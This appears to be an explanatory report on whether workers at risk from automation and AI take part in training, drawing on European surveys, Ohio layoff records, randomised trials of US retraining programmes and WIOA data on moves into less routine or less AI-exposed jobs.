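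When funding depends on enrolment, a college may also have to hire teachers and buy equipment before it receives money for the students. In a town that people are leaving, total enrolment can fall just when the college needs to start new courses. In a recession, more people apply to college, but state budgets shrink. Grosz cites research showing that community colleges reduce enrolment when their budgets are tight.

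Colleges also have to compete with what nurses and electricians can earn outside teaching. A factory closure may make it easier to find people to teach the trade that has just disappeared, but it won't lower the pay needed to hire nursing teachers.

Approval also takes time, because a new course usually needs the consent of a college committee, and often of a state agency and an accreditor too. The new federal Workforce Pell Grants add another delay, because a short course must have run for at least a year before it can qualify. If a plant closed in January 2027 and the local college started a new short course that September, students could not use the grants for it until at least September 2028.

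Faster approval would help after a closure like the one in Lexington, but it could also make it easier for colleges to expand the wrong courses. The manufacturing certificates that preceded job losses suggest that colleges can make this mistake. Short courses in rented space, taught by people on temporary contracts, would let a college respond without committing to a trade for 20 years.

### Are more students choosing hands-on trades?

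Vocational enrolment has been growing quickly. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects records from nearly all American colleges, counted about 871,000 students at community colleges with a strong vocational focus in spring 2025, about 91,000 (11.7%) more than a year earlier. In autumn 2025, enrolment across all community colleges rose by about 3%, while fewer undergraduates chose computer science.

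These figures fit the idea that young people are moving towards work that AI can't easily do, but they don't prove it. The 871,000 includes everyone at a vocational college, so it counts nursing and business students as well as future electricians. The Clearinghouse counts also don't show why people enrolled. Tuition costs and high construction wages could attract students to the trades even if they had never thought about AI.

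Colleges found room for many of these students, but it is unclear whether capacity has kept up with demand. Enrolment figures count only the people who got a place. A college with 40 welding booths reports 40 students whether it had 40 applicants or 100. Waiting lists would show the difference, but there appears to be no national count of them.

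## Do the workers and regions most at risk take part in training?

In European surveys that cover both occupation and recent training, workers in the most automatable jobs train the least. In Ohio, very few people who lost a job in a mass layoff went to college because of it. Rising enrolment at vocational colleges is weaker evidence about at-risk workers, because the new students may not be the people whose jobs are in danger.

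### Training by automation risk in Europe

In *What to do when the robots come?*, Koster and Brunori (2021) used 2016 European Labour Force Survey records for 1.62 million workers in 23 countries. Respondents reported whether they had attended a course, seminar, conference or private lesson outside the regular education system in the previous four weeks. Koster and Brunori assigned each occupation Frey and Osborne's probability of automation, and classed jobs below 0.3 as low-risk and those above 0.7 as high-risk.

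About 10% of the sample had trained in those four weeks. The share was between 14% and 20% in jobs with a probability of automation below 0.2, but only about 5% in jobs with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. It was just over 10% in jobs with a probability of about 0.95. Frey and Osborne's highest scores include office jobs such as bookkeeping, which may involve more courses than packing or assembly.

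People in automatable jobs tend to have less education, and less educated people train less whatever their job. Koster and Brunori therefore compared workers of the same age group, sex, education, industry and country. The odds of having trained (the chance of having trained divided by the chance of not having trained) were 22% lower in medium-risk jobs than in low-risk ones, and 31% lower in high-risk jobs. If 10% of low-risk workers train, this means about 7% of similar high-risk workers do. Across the whole sample, the gap averaged 2.4 percentage points.

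Training rates differed far more between countries than between risk groups. About 25% of workers in Sweden and Denmark had trained, compared with just over 1% in Croatia, Greece and Romania. After the adjustments, the gap between low-risk and high-risk workers was still significant in 13 countries but not in six others. Five of those six had the lowest training rates of all the countries, which left little room for a gap. Denmark was the only country where high-risk workers seemed more likely to train than similar low-risk workers, but this result reversed when Koster and Brunori analysed each country separately.

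*Risk of Job Automation and Participation in Adult Education and Training* compares 14 countries with different welfare systems, using the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. It counts any job-related course taken in the previous 12 months as training and treats a job as high-risk if its probability of automation is above 50%. The sample of 36,118 people excludes anyone who had changed employer in the past five years. Otherwise, a machinist who had retrained as a nurse would count as a low-risk worker who had trained, which would exaggerate the gap in training between low-risk and high-risk workers.

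| Countries | Trained, low-risk jobs | Trained, high-risk jobs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Norway, Sweden | 59% | 39% | 1.5 |
| UK, Ireland | 57% | 36% | 1.6 |
| Belgium, France, Germany | 54% | 31% | 1.75 |
| Czech Republic, Poland, Slovakia | 45% | 23% | 2.0 |
| Greece, Italy, Spain | 38% | 21% | 1.8 |

High-risk workers in Scandinavia were slightly more likely to train than low-risk workers in southern Europe, so a good national system can offset much of the disadvantage of high-risk workers. But in every group of countries, high-risk workers were less likely to train than low-risk workers, and differences in age, sex, education and type of employment did not fully explain the gap.

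### How much of the gap comes from education or employers?

Education accounts for much of the difference in training between workers in low-risk and high-risk jobs. In Koster and Brunori's results, the odds of training were about 2.7 times as high for people with a degree as for those who left school after the lower secondary level. That gap is much larger than the one between low-risk and high-risk jobs.

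The job still matters among people with similar backgrounds. The OECD's *Who is missing out?*, which uses the 2023 round of its skills survey, found that people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and kitchen assistants, were 34 percentage points less likely to train than people in skilled occupations. Adjusting for age, sex, parents' education, own education and pay reduced the gap to 22 points. Those characteristics therefore explain about a third of it. (Elementary jobs are not always easy to automate, so this is only indirect evidence about automation risk.)

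Employers probably explain much of the rest, because most adult learning happens at work, during working hours. An employer has little reason to train someone for a job it expects to automate. Silke Anger, Pascal Heß and colleagues found that German workers in jobs highly exposed to automation trained much less than others. Employers' financial support explained most of the difference, according to ROA, a Dutch labour market research centre. A free public evening course would not fully replace that support, since many other workers learn during paid working hours.

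Small companies tend to provide less training, and neither European comparison adjusts for company size. If people in automatable jobs more often work for small companies, company size also explains some of the apparent effect of automation risk.

These studies also rank jobs by their exposure to older technology. Generative AI affects many well-educated professionals, who already train the most, so the gap might shrink or reverse with newer exposure scores. It probably would not reverse for office clerks and secretaries, who make up much of the group that Manning and colleagues considered both highly exposed and least able to adapt. The OECD found that, in 11 countries, training rates for semi-skilled office and service workers were closer to those for workers in elementary occupations than to those for skilled workers.

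### Most courses are too short for retraining

Around 40% of adults in OECD countries take part in job-related learning each year, according to the OECD's *Trends in adult learning*. The share ranges from 13% in Korea to 58% in Finland and Norway. Over the past decade, participation has fallen in many countries and risen significantly only in Ireland and Estonia. Some gaps between groups narrowed, but mainly because groups that used to train most, such as men and high earners, now train less.

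The 40% figure is a poor measure of how many people are preparing for a different occupation. Only 8% of adults were in formal education. Of the other job-related courses, 42% lasted a day or less and another 40% lasted no more than a week. Health and safety was the most common subject. A meat cutter who spends a morning learning to lift boxes safely counts as a participant, but the course won't help much with finding a different job if the plant closes.

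Unemployed people are less likely to train than employed people (36% compared with 43%), though their courses tend to be longer. The difference exceeds 20 percentage points in England, Finland, Germany and Norway. It is much smaller in Austria and Switzerland, where employment services emphasise training. A country can therefore have high participation overall but poor access for people who have just lost the employer that used to train them.

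### Who goes to college after a mass layoff?

The best American evidence on displaced workers comes from *The Effect of Job Displacement on College Enrollment* (Minaya, Moore and Scott-Clayton, 2020), which links Ohio's payroll records to the enrolment records of its public colleges and universities. The displaced workers in the study had spent at least three years at a company with 50 or more employees, and lost their jobs when it closed or cut at least 30% of its staff in a single quarter between 2002 and 2009.

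Close to 10% of these workers enrolled in a public college after the layoff. They typically studied for five semesters, and 29% completed a degree. Some would have enrolled anyway, so not all of this enrollment was a response to job loss.

To estimate how many, Minaya and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed in work throughout the period. Leaving out an adjustment for earlier earnings, their model is:

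E(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + λ(i) × t + δ(k) + error

E is 0 until worker i first enrols and 1 from then on. a(i) accounts for lasting differences between people, and g(t) accounts for events that affect everyone in quarter t, such as a recession. λ(i) allows each person a separate trend, since some people become more likely to study over time, perhaps because they are young. δ(k) is the extra enrolment k quarters after a layoff, after accounting for these other terms.

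Layoffs raised enrollment among displaced workers by about one percentage point after three years, so about one in every 100 enrolled because of the layoff. Most of the others who enrolled would probably have done so anyway. Nearly all of the effect appeared in the first year.

| People counted | Extra enrolments per 100 displaced workers |
|---|---|
| Displaced workers in Ohio, public colleges | 1 |
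| Displaced manufacturing workers in Ohio, public colleges | 2.5 |
| Displaced workers aged 25 to 44 in Canada | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| All residents of American areas with mass layoffs, two-year colleges | 3 |

The last two rows come from earlier research by Frenette and colleagues and by Foote and Grosz, which Minaya and colleagues summarise.

In Ohio, manufacturing workers accounted for almost all the enrollment caused by layoffs. Among them, the effect was larger for those who had earned less than their colleagues. A year after the layoff, about four in 100 of the lowest-paid third had enrolled because of it, compared with two in the middle third and one in the highest-paid third. Lower-paid workers give up less income to study. They may also be younger, but the payroll records did not include age.

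The estimate of one in 100 depends on the method. It rises to 2.5 in 100 when the model doesn't include a separate trend for each person. Such trends can absorb part of a real response that builds up slowly, so the lower estimate may be too low. But people who stay in work for 13 years have unusually little reason to go to college, so comparing displaced workers with them may exaggerate the effect.

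The records also left out private colleges and colleges in other states. Displaced manufacturing workers were less likely to choose a public college in areas with many for-profit ones, which suggests that some went to those instead. Ohio's technical centres offer shorter career programmes, but Minaya and colleagues did not include them because only 769 displaced workers, about 1%, appeared in their records. That share is small, but it is about the same as the share who enrolled in a public college because of a layoff.

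Even if the true figure were three or four in 100, most displaced workers would not be retraining at a college. Many don't need to, because they find another job. Using similar Ohio data, Moore and Scott-Clayton estimated that a layoff reduced the chance of having a job several years later by 10 to 12 percentage points. For each additional college student, layoffs therefore left roughly ten more people without work.

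### Displaced workers and everyone else

Di Giacomo and Lerch's estimate of four extra college students for every industrial robot is compatible with these results because it counts all residents, and most of the new students are young people who put off full-time work. Suppose a commuting zone gains 100 robots and 500 people lose their jobs. About 400 more residents would go to college, but at the Ohio rate for manufacturing, only 12 or 13 of them would be workers who enrolled because they were laid off.

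*Training or Retiring?*, by 190researchblog, describes a study of local labour markets that found a similar division. Where companies installed more robots, more people took part in training, but they worked in local services rather than manufacturing. More manufacturing workers retired early. A regional official who saw only the total number of people in training could wrongly conclude that factory workers were retraining.

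### Do high-risk regions train less?

No one appears to have published a correlation between adult training and automation risk across European regions or English cities, though officials often assume that the workers and regions most at risk do take part in training. Kleine-Rueschkamp and Peñalosa, who work on regional employment at the OECD, write in *How to make upskilling work for people, places and productivity* (2025) that the places most at risk of losing jobs are often the least equipped to respond, but they give no training rates to support this.

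The 14-country comparison offers a rough substitute. The average probability of automation was about 42% in the Scandinavian countries and in the UK and Ireland, where at least half of adults had trained. It was about 50% in the other three groups, where between 30% and 42% had trained. The groups with lower risk trained more, but five groups are too few to establish a general pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

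*Some regions are better prepared for the rise of automation than others* (Workplace Insight, 2018) summarises research on England by Centre for Cities, a think tank. In the cities of the North and Midlands, 16% of workers had received training at work in the past year, compared with 18% in the cities of the Greater South East. The cities with the best school results, nearly all in the South East, were broadly less vulnerable to automation. This fits the idea that high-risk places train less, but the difference is only two percentage points. Job-related training in England also fell by 14% between 2004 and 2017, with declines in 42 of 55 cities.

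A small regional gap is what one would expect even if the gap between individuals is large. A region's training rate is:

T = h × T(high) + (1 − h) × T(low)

In the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia, 22.5% of workers in high-risk jobs take part in training, compared with 45.4% of workers in low-risk jobs. At these rates, a region where 20% of workers have high-risk jobs would have a training rate of 40.8%, and a region where 30% do would have a rate of 38.5%. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of high-risk workers therefore lowers a region's training rate by only 2.3 points.

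Risk does differ by about that much within some countries. The OECD found a gap of more than ten points between rural areas and cities in Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, and of less than two points in Luxembourg and the UK. It attributes most of these gaps to differences in education. The calculation assumes that high-risk workers train at the same rate everywhere. A planner would most want to know whether they train less in rural areas because courses are too far away. If they do, the regional gap would be larger than 2.3 points.

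Researchers could test this now by comparing the OECD's *Adult Training* data, which cover people aged 25 to 64 in large regions, with its figures on automation risk by region. They would have to account for the time period, because some training figures cover the past four weeks and others the past 12 months. A region measured over 12 months would look much better trained than an identical one measured over four weeks. Data for large regions also wouldn't show training in a single town like Lexington.

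### What stops people from training?

About one in four adults in OECD countries wanted to train but met a barrier, most commonly a lack of time, according to the OECD's *Why is participation not more common?*. Work commitments made up 29% of the reasons, family responsibilities 18%, the cost of training 13%, and an inconvenient time or place 9%. Being unable to find a suitable course made up only 3%.

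These answers come from all adults, most of whom have jobs. A displaced worker has more time, but no wage to live on while studying. The 9% figure could understate how much distance matters in a rural county, because it includes city residents who have several colleges nearby.

Many people report no barriers to training because they don't want to train. About half of adults neither took part in training nor wanted to. In a separate European survey, 70% of those who had not trained thought they didn't need to, according to the OECD's *To what extent do adults participate in education and training?*. This share ranged from 41% in the Netherlands to more than 90% in Bulgaria and Lithuania.

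Workers in high-risk jobs are especially likely to have neither trained nor wanted to. In the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia, this was true of 74% of them, according to *Risk of Job Automation and Participation in Adult Education and Training*. If everyone there who wanted training had received it, participation among high-risk workers would have risen from 23% to 26%, still far below the 45% of low-risk workers who had already trained. In Scandinavia, it would have risen from 39% to 52%, compared with 59% for low-risk workers. High-risk workers would also have remained behind in the other three groups of countries.

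Removing the barriers that people name would therefore not close the gap by itself, at least at first. But demand for training can change. Scandinavian countries have both the most training and the most people who want more, perhaps because someone who has taken a useful course is more likely to want another. A packer whose employer has never offered a course may not have considered how one could help.

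Demand for training also falls with age. In the OECD's 2023 data, 51% of people aged 25 to 34 had taken part in job-related learning, compared with 26% of those aged 55 to 65. Differences in education, pay and occupation explain only about half of this gap. For some older people, not training is probably a sensible choice, because they have few working years left to recover the cost of a course.

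### Do longer benefits, letters or nearby colleges help?

The clearest test of whether lost income keeps workers out of training comes from American unemployment insurance. Barr and Turner compared states with different benefit rules during the Great Recession. Minaya and colleagues report that Barr and Turner found ten extra weeks of benefit raised college enrolment among unemployed workers by about 1.8 percentage points. If the 3,200 workers laid off in Lexington responded in the same way, about 58 more of them would enrol. If they all claimed the full ten weeks, they would receive 32,000 extra weeks of benefit. Longer benefits help families in other ways, but they are an expensive way to increase enrolment unless they go only to people who are studying.

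Giving workers better information costs much less. During the same recession, Ohio and other states wrote to people on unemployment benefit to tell them they could get a federal Pell Grant for college. Areas sent the letters at different times for reasons unrelated to local demand for courses, so Barr and Turner could compare people who had received one with similar people who had not. The letters significantly increased enrolment. However, the letters reach only people who claim unemployment benefit, and at the end of 2019 only three in ten unemployed Americans were receiving it.

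Additional colleges don't seem to make much difference to enrollment where there are already several. Minaya and colleagues compared laid-off manufacturing workers in the six Ohio commuting zones with at least seven public colleges or universities with those in zones that had fewer. After three years, about 2.5 in 100 workers in the zones with more colleges had enrolled because of the layoff, compared with 3.5 in 100 in the others. This comparison can't show what would happen if a college opened in a place that had none.

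Similar tests of childcare or travel help for displaced workers are hard to find. The OECD's *Future-Proofing Adult Learning Systems in Cities and Regions* (2022) recommends flexible courses, personal career advice and financial incentives. It draws on workshops and a survey of 32 cities and regions, so it is a better guide to what local governments are trying than to what works.

Countries that spend more on training for jobseekers and people at risk of unemployment have higher participation overall, but not a narrower gap between workers in high-risk and low-risk jobs. Koster and Brunori found that workers in a country that spent one standard deviation more had 45% higher odds of training, enough to raise participation from 10% to about 14%. When they left out the countries with the highest and lowest spending, a simple comparison showed that participation rose with spending only among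 workers in low-risk jobs.

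## Does retraining move displaced workers into safer jobs?

American trials show that offering people training raises their employment and pay slightly on average. They provide much less evidence on whether the new jobs are harder to automate, so researchers have studied the records of public training programmes.

### What does an average programme achieve?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a review of worker retraining by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, who works for the company. They combined 56 randomised studies from the United States, in which a lottery decided who got an offer of training. If enough people take part, those with and without an offer should be alike in everything else, including motivation, so the offer probably explains any later gap in pay.

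On average, an offer of training raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, and each offer cost about $13,000. If the 3,200 workers who lost their jobs in Lexington responded the same way, offering all of them training would cost about $42 million, and between 64 and 96 more of them would have jobs.

At $1,000 a year, higher earnings would take 13 years to cover the cost. The government gets back more than half of its spending through extra tax and lower benefit payments, and Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that programmes roughly break even overall. The gains may shrink with time. *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's machine-written digest of the review, reports that the effect on employment fell from 2.8 points in the second year to 1.7 points in years three to five.

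These figures measure the effect of an offer, which is smaller than the effect of a course. Some people turn the offer down, and some who lose the lottery find training elsewhere. A simple adjustment is:

effect of training = effect of the offer ÷ (share who train with an offer − share who train without one)

If 80% of people with an offer train and 30% of people without one do, a $1,000 gain from the offer implies a gain of $1,000 ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = $2,000 for each extra person who trains.

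*The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a separate review of 40 programmes for unemployed people, found that training raised their chance of finding a job by a similar average of 2.6 percentage points.

The main federal programme did worse than this. Jacobs describes a national trial of WIOA's predecessor in which one-to-one job counselling improved employment and pay, but access to training brought no further gain within 30 months. People without that access could still pay for a course some other way, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Jacobs also points out how little evidence there is on workers whose jobs were automated. Most people in American public retraining have low incomes, and many have never had a secure job.

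### A lottery for health care training

Roodman and Massenkoff found that sector programmes produce gains several times larger than average. The Stochastic Parrot estimates that they raise lifetime earnings by about $60,000, compared with $14,000 for ordinary training programmes.

One of the best-known training programs, Project QUEST in San Antonio, Texas, was a response to Levi Strauss's closure of a local clothing plant in 1990, which put about 1,000 people out of work. Community groups set up QUEST to prepare residents for skilled jobs that employers were struggling to fill.

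Anne Roder and Mark Elliott of the Economic Mobility Corporation, a research organisation, tested QUEST with 410 people who applied for its health care training between 2006 and 2008. Applicants needed a high-school diploma or equivalent, and a lottery gave about half of them a place. QUEST paid for community college courses in subjects such as nursing and medical coding, and helped with costs such as childcare and transport. Participants who were weak in maths or English could take extra lessons first. All participants met a counsellor regularly, and staff helped graduates find work.

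People who lost the lottery could still enrol at the same colleges and look for help elsewhere, so the trial measured the value of QUEST's money and support rather than of going to college.

In the first year, the QUEST group earned less than the others because many were studying. They later moved ahead, and in the ninth year they earned about $5,000 more, according to Roder and Elliott's *Nine Year Gains* (2019). Researchers who stopped after 12 months would have judged the programme a failure.

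Nursing is also fairly safe from automation, so QUEST probably moved people into safer work. But most participants were women, and their average age was about 30. The trial doesn't show whether a 55-year-old machinist would have finished the course or found a hospital willing to hire him.

Other sector programmes have done well. Youth Today describes the first randomised trial of such programmes, in which Public/Private Ventures followed almost 1,300 people at three organisations for two years. Those who received training earned more and were more likely to have a job and to get benefits from their employer.

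### Why do copies often fail?

A sector programme can raise pay by getting people into a better-paid industry. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, found that programmes raised earnings more when they placed more trainees in the industry they had trained for. The gains lasted after people left their first job, which suggests that the job gave them skills or contacts that other employers valued. J-PAL's *Targeted job training programs* recommends teaching job-specific skills that are useful to more than one employer.

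These programmes also choose their trainees. According to The Stochastic Parrot, Per Scholas, which trains people for IT jobs, and three other programmes accept about one applicant in five. If the lottery takes place after this screening, the trial is a fair test of the programme for people who pass, but it can't show what would happen to applicants who were screened out. A college that copied the course but admitted everyone could get much weaker results, and a programme that kept the screening would turn away most of a laid-off workforce.

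The best-known failure involved the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, California. After trials found large gains there, the US government paid for copies of the programme in other cities. Many did not follow the original closely, and early gains faded even at the sites that followed it more closely. The Stochastic Parrot reports that the replication failed at every site. CET had close ties with employers in San Jose, which a new organisation can't gain just by using the same course materials.

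Luck may partly explain why copies of successful retraining programmes produce smaller gains. Suppose ten programmes all raise pay by $2,000 a year, but small trials estimate gains ranging from nothing to $4,000. Governments will copy the programme with the $4,000 estimate, and the copy's measured gain will probably be closer to $2,000 even if its staff do everything right.

Chetty and colleagues found that the effect of a single original programme also varied substantially between places and over time. An IT course can place most of its graduates in jobs while local firms are hiring, but very few after they stop.

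Expanding a successful programme creates further problems. *What Works at Scale?* examined recent trials and found that most programmes were small and in the largest cities, and that their participants were not a random sample of the people who might need training. A larger programme also needs local employers with enough vacancies for its graduates. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. They recommend rapidly expanding one leading programme for a specific group of workers and measuring the results.

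### Do trainees leave routine work?

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, looked for the answer in the records of about 23 million completed periods of participation in WIOA programmes. They compared people's pay and routine task intensity before and after the programme. Routine task intensity is a score for how far a job consists of repetitive tasks that follow set rules. Their index is:

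I = 0.5W − 0.25C − 0.25M

W is the change in pay. C is the change in routine cognitive tasks, such as copying figures into a form, and M is the change in routine manual tasks, such as packing boxes. All three are on a scale from −1 to 1. Jacobs and Canedy count any result above zero as a success.

Because pay makes up half of the index, a worker who moves to a job that is easier to automate can still count as a success. For example, if the pay term W is 0.3 and both routine scores rise by 0.1, the index is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10.

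Only about 5% of the participation periods included formal training. Most of the others involved lighter help, such as careers advice and job matching. The training share is low partly because the records include the public employment service, which helps jobseekers in general. In WIOA's adult and dislocated worker programmes, about two in five participants receive a training voucher.

Among participants with sufficiently complete records, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. These figures include both trained and untrained participants, so they don't measure how often courses fail. For example, a laid-off nurse who finds another nursing job after two meetings with an adviser doesn't need to retrain.

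Among people who trained, 76% earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to jobs with fewer routine cognitive tasks, and 29% to jobs with fewer routine manual tasks. The share was about 22% among people who had not trained. Jacobs and Canedy describe the difference as slight, although 39% is nearly twice 22%.

The average changes are less encouraging.

| Average change, on a scale from −1 to 1 | Trained | Not trained |
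|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Routine cognitive tasks | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Routine manual tasks | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Overall index | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Jacobs and Canedy's figures show that trainees' new jobs were slightly more routine on average than their old ones, especially in manual tasks. In one passage, they call the changes in routine tasks improvements, but their formula subtracts these changes, and the overall scores in the table are only correct if positive numbers mean more routine work.

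Lorry driving was by far the most common occupation after training, with 16% of trainees. Registered nursing and practical nursing, which requires a shorter course, had about 5% each. Before training, the most common occupations were customer service representative and cashier. Customer service representatives who become nurses have probably moved to safer work, but those who become lorry drivers may later have to compete with self-driving lorries instead of chatbots.

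A low routine task intensity does not mean that a job is safe from AI, and the same is true of a low score on the older automation measures, because a language model doesn't need a programmer to write down every rule. If a payroll clerk retrains as a junior programmer, the index may record an improvement even though AI can do much of the new job. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge this limit. They chose this older index because most of their records are from before 2023, and generative AI had little effect on jobs in those years.

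Missing data are a bigger problem, because only 1.2% of the records include the occupation codes needed to compare jobs before and after. To compensate, Jacobs and Canedy gave extra weight to people who were under-represented in the complete records. That can correct for age or income, but not for anything the records omit. For example, a well-run local office may both keep better records and offer better courses. The index also leaves out people with no recorded earnings after the programme, so the true results were probably worse.

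### Why a pay rise may have nothing to do with the course

By Jacobs and Canedy's measure, 61% of people who trained succeeded, compared with 58% of those who did not. The gap of three points does not measure the effect of training, because different people choose to train:

difference in results = effect of training + selection bias

Selection bias is the part of the earnings gap between trainees and other jobseekers that would exist even if nobody had trained. Suppose trainees go on to earn $38,000 and other jobseekers $35,000, but the trainees would have earned $37,000 without the course. Training raised their earnings by $1,000, and the other $2,000 of the gap is selection bias.

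Motivated people may be more likely to enrol, which would make training look better than it is. But selection can also make training look worse. About 62% of the WIOA trainees had low incomes, compared with 20% of other participants, and the trainees had earned roughly half as much before they entered. Even after a very good course, they might still earn less than the other participants.

Comparing each person's pay before and after the course avoids that problem but creates another. People often seek training just after their pay has fallen, which economists call the Ashenfelter dip. Take a worker who usually earns $9,000 a quarter. Her employer cuts her hours and then lays her off, and she averages $5,000 a quarter in the months before she enrols. After the course she earns $8,000. The comparison gives a 60% increase, but she is still $1,000 a quarter below her usual pay, and she might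 have reached $8,000 without any training.

Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of the trainees' gain is a recovery of this kind. They describe WIOA as mainly a "second chance" programme that helps vulnerable people back into work.

Selection also makes types of training hard to compare. Jacobs and Canedy recommend apprenticeships, which had a success rate of 71%. But employers choose their apprentices, and may choose people who would have done well anyway. Apprentices' work became no less routine, and their average pay change was 0.10, the same as for people with no training. Short courses in job readiness, meaning basic preparation for work, had a higher success rate of 73%, but people who took them tended to move into more routine work.

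### How much does the local office matter?

To find out what distinguished successful WIOA participants, Jacobs and Canedy trained a machine-learning model to predict who would score above zero, which counted as success. The model was right 72% of the time on records it had not seen, compared with about 60% for guessing "success" every time.

The local board was the third most useful predictor, after the person's previous occupation and industry. It ranked above age, education and the type of training, but far behind the first two. By one measure, it contributed only about a fifth as much to the predictions as previous occupation did.

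Even that contribution may have little to do with how well a board is run, because the board's name also identifies a place, with its own employers, wages and cost of living. The local unemployment rate ranked only 11th, perhaps because the board's name already gave the model some of the same information. Success rates were higher in low-wage states such as Alabama (67%) and Mississippi (63%) than in Massachusetts (47%) and New York (46%). Jacobs and Canedy think this is because an ordinary job is a bigger step up for someone who was earning very little. A laid-off manager in New York might find a reasonable job with a board's help and still count as a failure because the new job pays less than the old one.

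To identify the best boards, a government would therefore need to compare similar workers in similar local economies, or randomly assign some jobseekers to different services, rather than rank the boards by this index.

### Training towards AI or away from it

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, also used WIOA records, but they compared trainees with people who had received only job-search help. They matched each trainee with someone who had left the system in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group and had a similar level of AI exposure. They also matched as closely as they could on characteristics such as age, sex, education and location.

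Workers from occupations with above-average AI exposure earned about $1,470 a quarter more after training than the comparison workers they were matched with. That gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for workers from less exposed occupations. The exposed group included many former cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives, because the main exposure score dates from 2017 and covers an earlier generation of machine learning.

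Trainees who were aiming for highly exposed occupations gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the $1,470 average for all trainees who came from exposed jobs. In the Harvard Gazette interview *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, co-author Karen Ni cautiously suggests that exposed workers tend to do better if they aim for less exposed jobs. The gap does not prove that the choice of job made the difference, since people who choose data analysis may differ from people who choose nursing in ways the records don't capture.

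The revised version of the paper covers 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024. Hyman and colleagues now report that the gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute most of the increase to moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to courses that taught skills useful for working with AI. In the first version, they emphasised the shortage of workers in those years, which may have led employers to consider people they would normally have rejected.

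Hyman and colleagues also classify between 25% and 40% of occupations as "AI retrainable", meaning that people who left those occupations and trained tended to move into better-paid and more AI-exposed work, relative to their matches. The result shows that many people can learn such jobs, but not whether the jobs will last, because the pay figures cover only the first three quarters after the programme. A former paralegal who moved into a well-paid software job in 2021 would count as evidence that legal work is retrainable, even if AI took over much of the software job by 2026.

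### Ten years after a trade layoff

Hyman had earlier studied people who lost their jobs because of imports, in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). These workers could get Trade Adjustment Assistance only if a federal investigator approved their group's petition. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, and which one handled a case was largely a matter of chance. This gave Hyman something close to a lottery:

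effect of approval = difference in earnings ÷ difference in approval rates

Suppose lenient investigators approve 75% of petitions and strict ones 65%. Over the next ten years, workers whose cases went to lenient investigators earn $5,000 more on average. If the investigator affects earnings only through the decision, the extra approvals account for the whole gap, and each one raises ten-year earnings by an average of $5,000 ÷ 0.10 = $50,000.

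Using records for about 300,000 workers, Hyman estimated that those approved for retraining and income support earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those who were not. They were more likely to be employed and had higher pay. In the hardest-hit regions, they were also more likely to change industries and to move to places with better opportunities. Hyman attributes the lasting gains to the training rather than the income support. The advantage faded, though, and by the tenth year approved workers earned no more than the others.

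An earlier evaluation of the same programme, which compared participants with similar displaced workers outside it, found much worse results. Jacobs reports that participants were less likely to have a job in the first couple of years and still earned slightly less after four years.

The disagreement is partly due to timing, since people who spend two years in a classroom fall behind at first and need several more years to catch up. The choice of comparison group probably matters too. Someone who expects to find a good job quickly has little reason to join a long training programme, so the matched workers who didn't train may have had better prospects from the start. Hyman's method largely avoids this problem, but it measures the effect only for borderline cases, which one investigator would approve and another would reject.

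### Can the other results be reconciled?

Hyman and colleagues found a gain of $1,470 a quarter. That is almost $5,900 a year, compared with the $1,000 that Roodman and Massenkoff found in trials. The gap is partly because the trials measure the effect of being offered training, rather than of receiving it. Even if the effect of receiving training were twice as large, at $2,000, it would be only about a third of Hyman and colleagues' figure.

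Selection bias may account for some of the rest. Hyman and colleagues argue that their comparison is credible because caseworkers as well as jobseekers decide who can train, and because trainees and their matches had similar earnings in the three quarters before the programme. But a caseworker may recommend training for people who seem likely to finish a course and find a job, and the records don't cover reliability or enthusiasm. The main sample includes only people with earnings in every quarter measured, though the result was almost the same when the researchers relaxed that rule.

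A difference in method could explain why the two WIOA studies also seem to disagree about recent years. Jacobs and Canedy compare trainees' pay with their earlier pay, and the success rate they report fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023. Hyman and colleagues compare trainees' pay with that of similar people, and they found the largest gains from training in the same period. If trainees' pay stays flat while similar people's pay falls by $3,000 a quarter, the first method shows no progress and the second shows a gain of $3,000 a quarter.

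Studies also define a safer job differently, some by how routine the work is and others by its exposure to AI. A cashier who becomes a nursing assistant may do just as much repetitive physical work, so the routine score barely improves, but the same move can greatly reduce exposure to AI. Neither score measures whether the new job pays enough to live on or will still exist in ten years.

Both studies track pay for only a year or less after the programme. Leung and Pei (2023) followed unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college and compared them with similar people who did not. The students earned less for the first two years but about 6% more after three to four years. Most of the gain came from people who changed industry, particularly to health care. This is good evidence that some unemployed workers can retrain successfully for a different field, although Leung and Pei also had to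 rely on matching.

Chetty and colleagues have found a way to estimate how far such comparisons can be trusted. They used tax records covering all American adults to predict what each trainee would have earned without training, based on details such as work history and neighbourhood. They then checked their estimates against 37 randomised trials. If the estimated gain from a programme is $3,000 and the gain in the trial is $2,400, the $600 difference measures the method's error, though chance also affects the trial's result. Repeating this for all 37 trials shows how large the errors usually are, and therefore how much to doubt an estimate for a programme without a trial.

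The estimates were close to the trial results, and about 60% more accurate than those from older statistical methods. This matters because fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 American job training programmes have had a randomised trial. The result doesn't show that every matched study is reliable, since Hyman and colleagues had only three quarters of earnings data from before the programme, while Chetty and colleagues had much richer histories. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.

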